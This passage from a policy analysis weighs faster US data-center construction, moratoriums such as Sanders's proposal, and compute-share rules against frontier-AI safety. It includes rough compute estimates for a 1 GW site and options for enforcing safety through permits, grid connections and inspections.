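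Others were hostile. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, addresses readers as supporters of growth, progress and abundance, and complains that the "AI safety establishment is already printing the permission slips". Klein and Yglesias do not appear to have responded directly to the calls.

### Rules on models instead of buildings

One view is that construction and safety are separate matters. A county that rezones a field for a data center does not decide which model a company trains there, how it tests the model or when it releases it. The company can use the same building to train a new model, serve an old one or run safety experiments.

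The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, shows how a government could slow AI without restricting construction. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four tentative options:

- a temporary pause, enforced for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research
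- an age limit, under which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier can help with AI research
- a limit on each company's risk, as estimated by independent assessors

Under the second option, companies would have to publish most of their safety research. A company that passed off ordinary research as safety work would then fund that research and share the results with its competitors.

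However, minimum shares become weaker as companies build more data centers. A company that devotes 95% of its computing power to customers and safety has 5% left to make its models more capable. That 5% is 100 MW if the company has 2 GW of data centers and 500 MW if it expands to 10 GW, so the government would have to keep raising the minimum to hold the amount constant. Construction weakens waiting periods less, though a company with more chips can still do more research with its older models.

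The argument for separation also assumes that such rules are in place. BAAJA contains none, so companies decide for themselves how to use the additional power. The Institute for Progress reports that the leading companies use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve the public. Smith and colleagues assume a much smaller share for training, but they count all AI servers in the country, including those of companies that don't train frontier models.

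### The case for building at home

A stronger claim is that faster building helps safety, because American inspectors can visit a data center in Ohio more easily than one in Abu Dhabi. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, makes a version of this argument in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. When Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, companies kept building elsewhere in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Purser expects an American moratorium to send construction abroad in the same way, and the United States to lose the leverage that comes from hosting the data centers.

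Purser cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years. American data centers may draw 74 GW on average in 2030. The Gulf states could therefore replace only a small part of what a long American moratorium would stop, unless they built much faster than projected. But 2.3 GW of new capacity is enough for a very large training run, so a moratorium might push the most dangerous work abroad while most ordinary computing stayed in the United States.

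Congress can regulate what an American company does with its models even if the chips are abroad. Building data centers in the United States mainly makes it easier for inspectors to enter the site, examine the equipment and, if necessary, turn off the power. They still need a legal right to do these things, and BAAJA doesn't give them one.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) combine this argument with concern about China, and want democracies to host a larger share of the world's computing power. The Institute for Progress adds that a longer American lead would give companies time to be careful. It credits export controls with giving the United States about ten times China's computing power for AI and a lead of about eight months in models. Tighter controls could raise the computing advantage to well over 100 times and extend the lead in models by several months.

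By that estimate, American construction contributes little to the lead. If each tenfold increase in the ratio adds the same number of months, doubling American computing power adds about 30% of that number, or a month or two. Export controls and protection against theft add more. One of Smith's readers asked how the institute could want both to shift effort away from frontier models and to extend the American lead. The institute can answer that most of its measures to extend the lead would slow China, but its recommendations on electricity and data centers would speed up the United States.

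### Whether more power speeds up AI

Chris Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, and Kevin Frazier argued in April against a federal moratorium. They write in *The problem with pausing data centers* that "Pausing data centers is pausing AI", which they think rations progress and does not gain time for safety. But if a shortage of data centers slows AI, a law that gets them built sooner speeds it up, and abundance advocates who make the first claim have to accept the second.

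*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, supports the link between construction and AI progress. Developers once needed to rent only a small amount of computing power. To keep growing, they now have to build large data centers and wait for more chip factories. The longer these projects take, the more slowly computing power for training can grow. Epoch AI also expects companies to expand in steps so that they can stop if a larger model disappoints.

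The Institute for Progress cites an EPRI estimate that a single training run could require 4 to 14 GW by 2030. If runs grow that large, few companies could find enough power on the existing grid, so faster building would conflict more with slowing AI. Before then, BAAJA will probably have little effect on the pace of AI, because most developers are waiting for turbines and grid connections more than for federal permits.

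### What one gigawatt could train in 90 days

Suppose a company fills a site with Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia's standard server has eight of these chips and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Allowing 10% for cooling and other losses gives about 1,400 watts. (This is twice the average used earlier to estimate the chip's electricity bill, because a site must supply the whole server at full load.)

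1 GW ÷ 1,400 W ≈ 714,000 chips

Each chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. Meta reported reaching roughly 40% of the rated speed when it trained its Llama 3.1 model in 2024. There are 7.78 million seconds in 90 days:

714,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 7.78 million ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁷ operations

That is nearly 60 times what Meta used for the largest version of Llama 3.1, and 22 times California's SB 53 threshold for a frontier model. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a site equipped in 2026 could do more.

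If a lawsuit or a moratorium delays this site by two years but the company has another site half as large, it can do the same run there in 180 days and lose only three months. It can also wait for better training methods. The Institute for Progress thinks the computing power needed for a given result may be falling at least tenfold a year. The table shows how long the company would have to wait, at that rate and at a slower one, before a smaller site could get the same result in 90 days.

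| Size of the company's existing site | Wait if methods improve tenfold a year | Wait if they improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 4 months | 8 months |
| 250 MW | 7 months | 15 months |
| 100 MW | 12 months | 25 months |

With 100 megawatts and slow improvement, the company is better off waiting for the new site. In the other cases, it reaches the same result well before the two years are over. If it can open an equivalent site abroad after one year, the delay is at most a year. It might also send the chips to another American data center, and then delaying one site would affect the location of the training more than its timing.

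The two-year delay would still matter. Without the new site, the company could apply the better methods to far fewer chips, so its best model would be weaker and it would have less computing power for customers. Better methods also come partly from experiments that use many chips. If AI systems do most AI research, the number of chips limits how many of these systems can work at once, so a shortage would slow the process that worries Amodei most.

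A nationwide moratorium would have a larger effect than a delay to one site, because a company could not build in another state instead. But existing data centers would keep running. How long the moratorium delayed frontier AI would depend on how much computing power companies already had, how fast their methods improved and how quickly other countries built data centers.

### Safety advocates on moratoriums

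Bernie Sanders makes the best-known case that stopping data center construction would make AI safer. To support his proposed moratorium on data centers, he has quoted the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He argues that the country needs the moratorium because no pause followed. The letter also called for a government moratorium, but on training rather than construction.

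A construction ban has some practical advantages. It is simple to explain, and officials can check compliance from the road or by satellite, while checking a limit on training requires access to a company's computers. The same outside checks could help countries verify an international agreement.

A construction ban also leaves companies with fewer spare chips. If a rule instead limited how companies use their chips but let them keep buying more, they could use the whole stockpile for training as soon as the rule ended. The AI Futures Project warns that AI could then advance very quickly, although it thinks this matters more for a long international agreement than for American rules alone. After a construction ban ended, a company would still need about two years to get a typical new project running.

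Some supporters of a moratorium mainly want bargaining power. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) calls it "the only leverage we have" to win democratic control of AI, although the magazine also published the opposing case. Sanders's bill would keep the ban until Congress required government review of AI products before release, along with protections for workers, electricity customers and local communities. That would give AI companies a reason to accept safety rules. But they would also have to wait for agreement on labor and subsidies, which have little to do with frontier risk and would make a deal harder to reach.

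Other people who take frontier risk seriously oppose the moratorium. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even a year-long freeze might delay frontier AI by only a few months, because companies would get more out of their existing chips and prepare power supplies for when construction resumed. The author expects the economic damage and competition with China to create pressure for repeal, and favors an international treaty against superintelligence with monitoring of data centers.

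The author worries more that a moratorium could make safety look like a left-wing environmental cause and turn Republicans against later safety laws, because most of the public dislikes data centers for their water use, energy use and cost. Yet most Republicans supported a national moratorium in Heatmap's May poll, which suggests the cause was less partisan than the author feared. The author would most like the bill to make a pause easier to discuss in Washington and then fail. Purser has a similar concern, but one of her readers replied that the bill might introduce people worried about jobs or the environment to frontier risk in a way that respects those concerns.

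Purser also objects that the bill covers too much. It applies to any site above 20 megawatts that supplies at least 20 kilowatts to each server rack, which would include some data centers for ordinary business computing. She would rather empower a government safety institute to require evaluations of frontier models. She and the LessWrong author ask what Sanders would do with the extra time. Amodei writes that the same question made him skeptical of a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks today's models are useful enough for that research to justify going slower.

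### Safety conditions in permits and grid connections

If power is hard to get, the government could in principle supply it only to companies that follow safety rules. An agency with legal authority over AI safety would have to set the conditions, and most agencies that approve data centers lack that authority.

| Approval | Who controls it | Main obstacle to a safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county | Conditions normally have to concern the effects of the building |
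| Air or wetland permit | State or federal environmental agency | The law concerns pollution or water |
| Grid connection | Utility, state regulator, grid operator, FERC | Their authority concerns rates and reliability |
| Lease of federal land | The agency that manages the land | Companies can build elsewhere |
| Federal loan | The lending agency | Rich companies may not need it |

Federal land and loans are the easiest places to start, because the government can negotiate terms as a landlord or lender. Biden used leases this way. For the other approvals, Congress or a state legislature would probably have to change the law first. If a state environmental agency denied an air permit because a company had not tested its models for biological risks, the company would have a strong case in court.

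Timing is another difficulty, because an agency issues a construction permit years before the company trains most of the models that will run in the building. The owner may also be a cloud company that rents chips to many developers. A permit condition would then have to require the owner to put safety terms in its customers' contracts, and someone would have to check that the customers followed them.

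One advantage of enforcing AI safety orders through grid connections rather than construction permits is that a data center needs its connection every day. Some flexible connections already let a grid operator cut a site's power during a shortage, and an operator could use similar equipment to enforce an order from a safety agency. But an electricity meter can't show which model a site is training, and grid operators have no staff to judge whether a model is dangerous. A company could also escape the rule entirely by generating its own power, so broad enforcement through the grid would give companies another reason to build on-site gas plants.

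Evaluators inside the companies are best placed to check a safety condition. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and that the White House has encouraged similar steps across the industry. The AI Futures Project would have auditors check how companies divide their computing power, perhaps with devices that monitor the connections between chips. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could set the standards, but the Institute for Progress thinks it needs at least $84 million a year. A government agency would still have to impose penalties, since an outside evaluator can report a violation but cannot fine the company or shut down its data center.

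Under the institute's newest plan for faster permits, communities would volunteer to host industrial zones, and developers would get faster federal permits after signing enforceable agreements on matters such as tax revenue, school funding or apprenticeships. Developers would also have to supply enough new power and protect other customers from the cost. Unlike the Special Compute Zones, the plan does not require developers to follow guidelines for protecting model weights in exchange for faster permits, though the institute recommends such guidelines in the same report.

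Rules that apply directly to developers, like SB 53, avoid most of these problems because they apply at whichever site the company uses. Permits could still help inspectors. A permit for a very large data center could require the owner to register the site, admit inspectors and leave room for monitoring equipment, which is probably cheaper to install during construction than afterward. The institute has proposed building one fully verifiable data center to test the technology.
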